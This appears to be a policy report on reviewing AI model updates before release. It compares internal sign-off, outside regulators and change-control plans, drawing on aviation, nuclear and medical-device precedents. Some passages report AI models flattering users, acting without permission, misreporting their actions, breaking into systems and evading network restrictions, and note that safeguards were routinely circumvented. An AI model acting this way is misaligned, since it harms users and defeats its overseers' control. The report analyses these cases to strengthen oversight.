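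### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Ten days later it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. As mentioned earlier, the updated model congratulated a user for stopping their medication. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and mostly about training. The company had adjusted the model's personality and given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also explains how the update passed review.

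During this kind of training, the model writes answers, and the company scores them using several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or well liked. The model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

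The combined update then went through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests with the power to block a release mostly covered malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, were less happy. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style.

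None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. The Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company release a model whose goals differed so clearly from those OpenAI wanted.

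OpenAI had to weigh good scores against the unease of some experienced testers. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". Neither account identifies who made it.

The trial was a poor way to settle the disagreement because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had supplied the new reward signal. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, training on their approval makes the model more flattering, and a trial that measures approval makes this look like an improvement. Only the testers had evidence that did not depend on what users liked, and they had no veto.

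The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Staff watched the results over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The rollback worked because the old version was still available, but some users had the faulty update for four or five days.

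OpenAI then changed its procedure. It said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even if the scores looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be small, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

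These changes address the right problem, but the accounts do not describe a veto for the testers. Whoever makes the next decision still has to judge how much weight to give the testers' doubts. An outside reviewer might not have done better in April, since the scores gave little cause for alarm. The testers' notes would have been the most useful thing to send the reviewer.

### Changed instructions at xAI

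OpenAI reviewed its update and made a bad decision, whereas some changes to xAI's chatbot Grok seem to have reached users without a proper decision to release them.

In February 2025 users found that the system prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction. One of the company's engineering leaders said that an employee had added it without approval.

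On 14 May Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15am Pacific time, bypassing the usual review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

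Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. This time xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the version of Grok on X. The update had brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and another to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok tended to reply with extremist posts too. xAI said the faulty code was in use for 16 hours.

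The remedy for the May incident is a technical lock that requires a second person's approval to change the instructions. Better tests would not have prevented the incident, because nobody had to run them before making a change. OpenAI's framework includes a similar security control for its most dangerous models, with several people approving changes to critical infrastructure. The July incident suggests that such a lock must also cover any code that can add to the instructions. xAI's explanation did not make clear whether anyone had considered how the update would affect Grok's behaviour.

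These are the company's own accounts, and outsiders could not check who made the changes. Users could see the results within hours because Grok posted them in public. A similar change to a private chatbot might have lasted much longer.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal review can also stop the release of an important product. On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, in October. The company said the model had not met its safety standards.

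Astra 6.1 was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks, but worse at respecting the limits that users set. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe, and it did not always report its actions accurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said that persistence and obedience were difficult to balance, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

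OpenAI did not let the new model's greater usefulness make up for its worse behaviour, which is how a comparison with an earlier version should work. With GPT-4o, the company had let popularity outweigh its testers' doubts.

Outsiders can verify only part of this story. They know that OpenAI cancelled the October release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave a consistent reason, listing the model among those the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said only that the model had done worse in two safety evaluations, which the press reports did not identify. Without the names and scores, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the pass mark in advance. Many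 of the details also come from a single Wall Street Journal report, so other articles repeating them add little confirmation.

Some evidence that seems to support pausing GPT-6.1 Astra concerns other models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute found the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than older models to carry out simulated attacks that nobody had authorised. According to OpenAI, an agent of its own that got around network restrictions on 20 September was not GPT-6.1 Astra either.

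It is also hard to know how much of the decision was due to OpenAI's procedure and how much to outside pressure. In July the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and days before the decision OpenAI had suspended some work on its most capable systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California later sued, alleging that the company put growth ahead of safety. Another accident would have badly damaged OpenAI, and a developer that attracted less attention might have released a similar model.

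The case is still strong evidence that a company will sometimes stop its own flagship product, but it does not show how often internal review succeeds. Developers usually do not announce the updates they abandon and have even less reason to announce the objections they overrule.

### Company employees who act for the aviation regulator

OpenAI has compared its plans for safety cases with practice in aviation and nuclear power, but called such rigour an aspiration, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The limits of internal sign-off are best documented in aviation.

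American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate some of its work to private individuals and companies. Under the present system, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a company to examine its own designs, and selected employees make official findings on the agency's behalf. A Boeing engineer can therefore find that part of a Boeing aircraft meets federal standards. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and can take them back. It would need far more engineers to check every part of an airliner itself.

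The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.

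In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect, so it raised the limit on that movement to 2.5 degrees. It also stopped requiring the second kind of signal, so one faulty sensor could activate the software repeatedly.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its certification engineers had documents describing the earlier, weaker version of MCAS, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. A panel of international aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognise. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. A jury later acquitted one of those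 pilots of fraud.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

MCAS is an example of a *missed change*, one that needs fuller evaluation but passes as minor. Boeing had made a failure both more likely and more dangerous, while the FAA's main safety engineers were still evaluating the earlier design. The FAA was also delegating more of the work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 certification plans initially to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the inspector general.

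Employees who act for the FAA are supposed to put its interests first. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that several of them had known about a Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. Boeing considered that delay potentially catastrophic, but none of these employees told the FAA.

Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The results suggest that many did not feel independent of their managers despite their formal duty to the regulator, though they do not show how often pressure changed a finding.

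Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, including later changes. The FAA has to approve the employees who do delegated work at large manufacturers and assign its own advisers to them. The law prohibits managers from interfering with these employees. Before delegating findings about a critical design feature, the FAA must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

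Some pressure remained. In 2021 the FAA interviewed a small sample of the Boeing employees concerned, and 35% reported problems, including pressure. In 2024 an expert panel required by the reform law found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce the risk of retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay.

In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it proposed fines of about $3.1 million for safety violations in 2023 and 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. Two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing final safety certificates for some of its new aircraft, alternating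 weeks with the agency's own inspectors.

The FAA evidently still thinks delegation can work with closer supervision. AI developers' internal reviewers are in a weaker position than Boeing's because they do not act for a regulator, and no agency approves their appointment or can take over their decisions.

### What a second signature adds

Reviewers inside a company have a large advantage over outsiders because they can see almost everything. They can read the training data, question the engineers and examine a fault within an hour of its discovery. If the company gives them a separate reporting line and a veto, they can stop a manager from releasing a bad update to meet a deadline.

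Adding more reviewers helps only if they do not all depend on the same evidence. Suppose three reviewers each overlook 30% of harmful updates, and any of them can veto a release. If their mistakes are independent, all three overlook the same harmful update with a probability of

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Now suppose they all rely on one set of tests, which contains nothing relevant to one harmful update in five. All three then approve those updates, and the probability becomes

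0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.22, or 22%.

A fourth reviewer reading the same results would hardly change this figure, but a tester who spent a day talking to the model might. Giving more people a veto also delays more harmless updates. If the three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of harmless updates, independently of one another, the company will hold up about 14% of them.

A blind spot in the tests would affect internal and outside reviewers equally if both relied on them, but shared incentives are more of a problem for internal reviewers. Everyone in a company may own shares in it, fear losing a race with a competitor or want colleagues' work to succeed, and moving a reviewer to another department doesn't change this. An internal veto also can't bind a chief executive who has the power to ignore it or to replace the person who holds it.

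Making internal reviewers independent also does little to convince outsiders, who see only the decision and perhaps a summary of the reasons. A developer could give them better evidence by publishing how many updates its reviewers objected to each year, how many of those it released anyway, and how many it later had to roll back.

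## Submitting an update to outside reviewers before release

When an update needs an outside body's consent, the developer uses internal sign-off only to decide what to ask for. It then has to show its evidence to people who did not build the update, answer their questions and wait for a decision. No AI law yet requires this kind of review for safety-relevant updates in general, but nuclear operators and medical device makers have gone through it for decades.

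### More power from an old reactor

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company, wanted to run the three reactors at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama at about 14% more power. Each reactor's licence sets its maximum power, so TVA needed licence amendments from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

An amendment application describes the change, gives the safety analysis behind it and marks up the licence pages that would change. The operator must also say whether the change would significantly increase the likelihood or consequences of a known accident, create a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a safety margin. If the NRC agrees that the change would do none of these, it can grant the amendment before completing any public hearing; otherwise, any hearing must come first.

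NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review, which normally takes up to 25 working days. They then tell the operator how many hours they expect the review to take and when they expect to finish. A routine request typically takes a few hundred hours, and the NRC bills the operator more than $300 for each hour. The public has 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing.

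Specialists then read the parts of the application in their own fields and send written questions, which operators usually answer within about a month. The specialists may also inspect the operator's calculations. At the end, the staff write a safety evaluation that explains the decision, and the NRC publishes it with trade secrets removed. An operator whose application fails can demand a hearing before a panel of administrative judges and later go to federal court.

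For years the NRC's general target was to finish 95% of licensing requests within a year. TVA's request to increase power at Browns Ferry took far longer. TVA first applied in 2004 and withdrew the application ten years later, before the NRC had made a decision. It applied again in September 2015, and the NRC approved the increase in August 2017, about 23 months later.

One difficulty was the steam dryer, a large metal structure that removes water droplets from the steam. After the NRC approved a similar power increase at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, the stronger flow of steam made a dryer there vibrate until pieces broke off. Reviewers therefore questioned later applicants closely about their dryers. TVA replaced the dryers at Browns Ferry, and the amendment required TVA to raise the power in stages and check for vibration at each stage.

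### A new seal for the duodenoscope

Olympus first introduced the sealed channel on its duodenoscope without a new clearance, but the scope eventually went through the 510(k) procedure. The company had to describe the redesigned seal, compare the scope with one already on sale, and supply laboratory evidence that hospital staff could clean it by following the instructions.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes up to 15 days to check that such an application is complete. It aims to raise any major problems by day 60 and to decide 95% of applications within 90 days. But the agency stops counting days when it asks for more evidence, and the company then has up to 180 days to reply. If the FDA spends 60 days on an application, waits 100 days for new tests and needs another 30 days to review the results, it has met its 90-day target even though the company has waited 190 days.

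The FDA has also promised the industry that the average wait, including the time companies take, will fall to 112 days. Olympus waited more than a year. A company changing its own cleared device can often file a shorter application if established tests can check the change, and the agency tries to decide these applications in 30 days.

After the FDA cleared the redesigned scope, Olympus introduced a yearly inspection of the seal. A company that disagrees with a refusal has 30 days to ask for a more senior official to review it, and the FDA normally has 45 days to respond. If the agency misses a deadline, the company still has to wait for clearance.

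These schedules depend on large staffs. The FDA's device centre has roughly 2,000 employees and decides more than 3,000 of these applications a year. The NRC spends close to a billion dollars a year and has fewer than 3,000 employees for all its work, including supervising about 94 power reactors.

### Software updates for cars

Neither procedure suits a product whose maker can change it overnight. UN Regulation 156, which the European Union and Japan apply to new vehicles, addresses this problem by requiring review of the manufacturer's update process as well as some of the updates.

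An approval authority first examines how the manufacturer plans, tests and records software updates. If the process is adequate, the authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether the new software affects any approved feature, such as the brakes or steering, and record its reasoning.

A carmaker can release a new menu for the music player without going back to the authority that approved the car. But if an update changes the steering in a way that alters what the authority approved, the carmaker has to go back to the authority before releasing it. The authority may accept the existing test results, ask for new ones, extend the approval or refuse.

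A car's approved software can carry a separate identification number for each set of technical rules. For example, the manufacturer changes the steering number when an update requires a new or extended steering approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the approval documents.

An AI developer could number its safeguards in a similar way. One number might cover everything that protects against questions about nerve agents, including the filter, the system prompt and the weights. If an update to any of these affected the protection, the developer would need approval for a new number. This would work best for filters and tools, because retraining can affect every safeguard at once. It also has the usual weakness of self-screening, since the developer decides which updates need approval.

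### A submission for the imaginary chatbot

In the earlier screening form example, one update went to an outside body because it would let the chatbot buy things on the web. The invented entries in the table show how that submission might go.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Contents | The developer sends the baseline, a description of the new tools, test results for both versions, and its internal reviewer's objections |
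| Access | Reviewers get the exact version intended for release, with and without its filters, and an imitation shop where purchases cost nothing |
| Questions | Reviewers ask why the model added an unwanted warranty in 9 of 400 purchases |
| Decision | The reviewing body gives its answer and written reasons by day 30 |
| Conditions | The user must confirm every purchase, and only 1% of users get the tools in the first month |
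| Appeal | The developer has 30 days to ask for a review by an official who took no part in the decision |

Testing the model with its filters off lets reviewers see whether it behaves safely on its own or depends on a filter that somebody may later loosen. Reviewers also need the digital fingerprint of the weights and the full system prompt. Otherwise, they could approve one version while users receive another.

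The submission should include internal objections because testers may notice problems that the scores don't show, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Reviewers of an AI model have a big advantage over the NRC's engineers because they can test the model directly. The engineers had to rely heavily on TVA's calculations, since nobody could run Browns Ferry at a dangerous power level to see what happened. A reviewer with access to an AI model can ask it thousands of questions in a day and let it make bad purchases in a simulated shop without hurting anyone.

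Testing a model as it works in a realistic setting is harder than grading its answers. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* quotes computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who gives the example of booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the model booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake along the way, such as sending a passport number to the wrong website. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for this kind of test.

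### The American voluntary review

The nearest American equivalent is based on a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary review within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

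A developer can ask whether a model it is still building falls into this group. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. A public release may come later. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some in the industry wanted 14.

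| | Nuclear amendment | 510(k) clearance | US review under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually within a year | 90 days on the FDA's clock | Up to 30 days of access |
| Result | Approval or refusal | Clearance or refusal | An assessment, which agencies share "as appropriate" |
| Conditions | Part of the licence | Mostly through the instructions for use | Government helps choose the early users |
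| Appeal | Hearing, then court | Senior official | None in the order |

Since the order creates no approval requirement, there is no refusal for a developer to appeal.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the deadline of 1 August. Semafor reported that the framework would probably follow evaluations already under way, and that major developers had not seen the details before a briefing at the White House. The administration does not plan to publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the text released. It is hard for a small developer to prepare a good submission when only its larger competitors have read the rules.

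Keeping the test questions secret is easier to justify, because a developer could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Neither reason explains why the government needs to hide the deadlines, the documents it expects or the kinds of model it covers. A Semafor column objects that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but also argues that the government has little to hide yet because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

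The order does not mention updates to released models. It refers to models "under development" and to "new AI models", which could include a more capable successor with its own name. The order probably doesn't cover a looser filter or a reworded system prompt on an existing model, because neither creates a new model to share with trusted partners. The unpublished framework could still cover such changes. According to people who spoke to Politico, it applies only to the best American models.

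There was still no public answer in early December. Officials met the signatories of the separate White House accord on 3 December. The dates they agreed, as reported by Reuters, were for checks on the companies' own controls and included no requirement to submit an update before release.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The first prominent review came before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The White House had asked for the restriction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

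Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that the Commerce Department's testing centre had evaluated the model and that OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The article described the restriction as over, so it seems to have lasted about two weeks. That is fast by NRC or FDA standards, but outsiders do not know what the evaluators found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

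The review was legally voluntary, but OpenAI might have found it difficult to refuse because the government had forced Anthropic to restrict two models two weeks earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* points to confusion about how voluntary the process was and names three parts of the government involved in the discussions with OpenAI.

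TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Altman had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked the government choosing the customers. OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that political appointees were picking companies without any law or oversight. Her criticism would apply even if the restriction was justified, because a company outside the 20 had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal.

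Much less is public about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in phases on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The framework was complete by then, so this release could have shown how the new procedure worked, but outsiders cannot tell whether federal reviewers had the model, for how long, or whether they asked for changes.

### Stopping a model without a review

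The American government can also block access to a model without using the review. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic, which had introduced both models only days before, responded by disabling them for everyone.

Mythos and Fable use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was intended for the public. The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Users had been without Fable for 19 days.

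The order did not explain the security concern in any detail. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in his field believed the concern had a factual basis. He could not see any classified evidence, so the government may still have been right, but neither the public nor most experts could check.

Other regulators also have emergency powers. The NRC can order an operator to shut down a reactor immediately, but it must give its reasons, and the operator can demand a hearing. Brad Carson, who leads a political group that supports AI safety, similarly said the government could properly recall a dangerous AI model if it did so openly and fairly, but he called its current approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Members of Congress have proposed a defined power to halt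 dangerous models, although *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sponsor of one leading bill was still rewriting it.

Anthropic's case also changes how to read the opening list of possible arrangements. A developer may be free to release a model under the rules on AI and still be stopped from offering it by a law written for another purpose. Export controls are a poor substitute for safety review because they concern who may receive a technology, so a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to Americans would not be an obvious target.

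### British tests and Chinese filings

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It has no power to stop a release. In one early case, it tested an update to an existing model, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released under the same name on 22 October 2024.

The institute and its American counterpart had tested the new version before release and published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Both found that known techniques could routinely get round the model's safeguards, as they could with other companies' models. Anthropic may have learned of the problem in time to respond, but customers deciding whether to adopt the update during those four weeks did not have the report.

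A similar delay occurred with GPT-6 Astra. The institute's finding about unauthorised simulated attacks became public in late September, more than three weeks after the phased release began. The tests helped outsiders understand the model, but the finding came out too late for them to object before its release.

China asks for more before a first public launch. Under technical guidance from 2024, a provider has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with political ones such as incitement to overthrow the state. The provider draws at least 1,000 of these to test the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

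The provider sends its assessment to the provincial office of the internet regulator, which passes it to the national office. Officials also test the model by asking it questions themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were testing large batches of answers, many on politically sensitive subjects. A company that builds its service on another firm's filed model usually goes through a simpler local registration.

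Because the pass marks are fixed, the provider's own reassessment after an important update is a weak check. If the filed version refused 99% of forbidden questions and the new one refused 95%, the new version would answer five times as many of them and still pass. A provider following the guidance would have no reason to report the decline unless details in its filing had also changed. Comparing the new version's refusal rate with the filed version's would reveal the decline.

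### What outside reviewers can add

An outside reviewer does not lose a bonus when a launch is delayed. The FDA's handling of thalidomide shows how much this financial independence can matter. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, which was already popular in Europe as a sedative. A new drug could then go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor in charge of the application, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and asked for more. Each new submission restarted the 60-day review period, and the company complained to her superiors about the delay. By the time it withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors in Europe and Australia had linked the drug, thalidomide, to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but Kelsey had kept it off general sale in the United States. Congress then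 changed the law so that companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it.

Kelsey had a veto and was willing to use it to delay a product whose evidence was thin, though she did not discover the birth defects herself. An adviser with the same doubts could have written a report but could not have delayed the product.

Outside reviewers can also learn from one company's mistakes and question the next company about them, as the NRC did with steam dryers. AI developers rarely see their competitors' unreleased models or private test results. A government laboratory could give every new model the same secret test questions, and it would notice if the same trick got past three companies' filters.

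Government reviewers may also know things they cannot tell a company. An intelligence agency might know which industrial control systems a hostile state is trying to break into, and could test whether a new model would help with the attack. The executive order puts the NSA in charge of the threshold partly for reasons like this. The Semafor column argues that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, for attack as well as defence. An agency that wants to use a model for hacking has an interest in the outcome that differs from the public's interest in a safe product.

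A reviewer that is independent of the developer may still face political pressure. AP reported in November that, according to two former officials, the American testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings, while others think a closer connection might bring the centre more money and influence.

Publishing the centre's assessments would provide some protection against political pressure. But in June officials told the centre to stop publishing them while the government implemented the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

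### Delay, staff and borrowed evidence

With a 30-day review, a developer that updates its model every week would have about four updates under review at once. Each would build on the one before it, so if the reviewers rejected the first, the developer would have to rebuild and retest the other three.

Reviewers' time would also run out quickly. Suppose five developers each submit three safety-relevant updates a month, or 180 a year, and each review takes 300 hours, as it does for a routine nuclear amendment. The reviews would take 54,000 hours a year. If each reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, the agency would need 36 full-time reviewers. At an assumed 250,000 dollars each per year, they would cost 9 million dollars a year.

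The American centre's budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP. It has no permanent leader. In April, its director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. AI companies can also pay experienced testers far more than a government can, so a larger budget alone would not solve the problem.

Each outside reviewer increases the risk of a leak. Someone who stole a model's weights from a government laboratory could remove the safeguards, and even a leaked list of the questions that got past a filter would help an attacker. This is why the executive order calls for protection against hackers and disloyal insiders. Reviewers can lower the risk by testing the model on the developer's computers, but the developer could then see their questions unless the two sides set up the system to prevent it.

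Reviewers also depend on the developer for much of their evidence. The developer chooses which version to send, knows what went into the training data and may be the only party that can explain an odd result. The outdated documents on the Boeing 737 MAX show how badly such dependence can mislead a regulator. AP notes that AI companies can limit what independent testing firms see and can stop using them. A reviewer would be harder to mislead if it had legal power to demand documents and if false answers carried penalties.

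Even a regulator with good access and a veto can approve a dangerous product. In May 1999 the FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx after trials involving about 5,000 patients. In a later trial of 2,586 people, 46 of those taking Vioxx suffered heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 taking a placebo. The difference became clear only after about 18 months. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

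Most patients in the original trials had not taken the drug long enough to reveal the danger. Heart attacks are also common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. A trial in 2000 suggested a problem, but the FDA did not add the information to the drug's label until 2002.

An AI update could cause harm that is just as hard to recognise. If a chatbot made lonely users slightly more dependent on it over a year, a 30-day review would be too short to detect the change, whoever conducted it. Approval might make matters worse if the developer and its users then stopped looking for problems.

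### When harm comes before release

All these procedures assume that the product is fairly harmless until customers get it. That is true of a new drug kept in storage, but an AI model that can use a computer may cause damage while its developer is still training or testing it.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, and the agent that got around network restrictions in September did so during a training run. Even a perfect review just before release would not have prevented either incident. Such a review also would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own engineers, who might give it more access to important systems than any customer would.

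One answer is to require review at several stages. The developer might need separate consent before it lets a partly trained model use the internet, before employees use it widely, and before release. The NRC's amendment for Browns Ferry set similar stages after approval, requiring TVA to stop and check for vibration before raising the power further.

Before a training run starts, there is no finished model to test. Reviewers would have to judge the precautions instead, for example by checking whether the training computers can reach the internet, who watches the model's actions, and how quickly someone can shut it down. One direct test is to give an older model the task of escaping and see how far it gets.

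OpenAI's September 2026 plans for safer training are a step toward outside review because they include safety cases. If the company both writes and judges a safety case, this is still internal sign-off, just done earlier. An outside reviewer could ask for the safety case before training and compare it with what happened during the last run.

Reviewers of an update can at least examine the old version before the new training begins. If that version has already tried to get around its restrictions, they can insist on stronger barriers before the developer makes the model more capable.

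## Approving planned changes in advance and letting urgent fixes through

A regulator that reviews every update separately can fall behind even a slow developer. For AI medical devices cleared through the US 510(k) process in 2024, the median time to a decision was 151 days, far too long for a chatbot with monthly updates.

A pre-approved change plan can avoid much of this delay. The FDA calls its version for medical devices a *predetermined change control plan*. In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve such plans, and manufacturers can choose whether to submit one.

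### What the FDA asks for

The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It covers all three main routes to market, from 510(k) clearance to full approval (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The December 2024 edition describes the three parts of a change control plan in detail.

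The *description of modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA wants a small number of specific, testable changes and an estimate of how often the manufacturer will make them. The manufacturer also states whether people or software will install each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version. The manufacturer sets the pass marks, or *acceptance criteria*, in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the one the FDA originally authorised, so a series of small declines should show up.

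The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might affect one another, and what would happen if the manufacturer made all of them.

Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind to improve accuracy, or making the software work with another brand of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software examines photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its plan could allow the manufacturer to add smartphones whose cameras meet a stated standard. Adding a heat-sensing camera that the plan does not mention would need a new submission, as would a version for patients.

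If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. It may repeat the tests only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. The manufacturer also has to test the update the way the plan describes. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the protocol, so it would need a new submission.

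An unexpected improvement can also fall outside a plan. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it and finds that it can now predict instability. The manufacturer must make a new submission before advertising this ability, because the FDA never reviewed a method for testing predictions.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can ask a court to stop it. Changing the plan normally requires another submission. The FDA then wants a summary of the updates made under the old plan, but does not intend to review them again.

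### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can look similar, and a surgical biopsy to tell them apart carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a plan for changing it.

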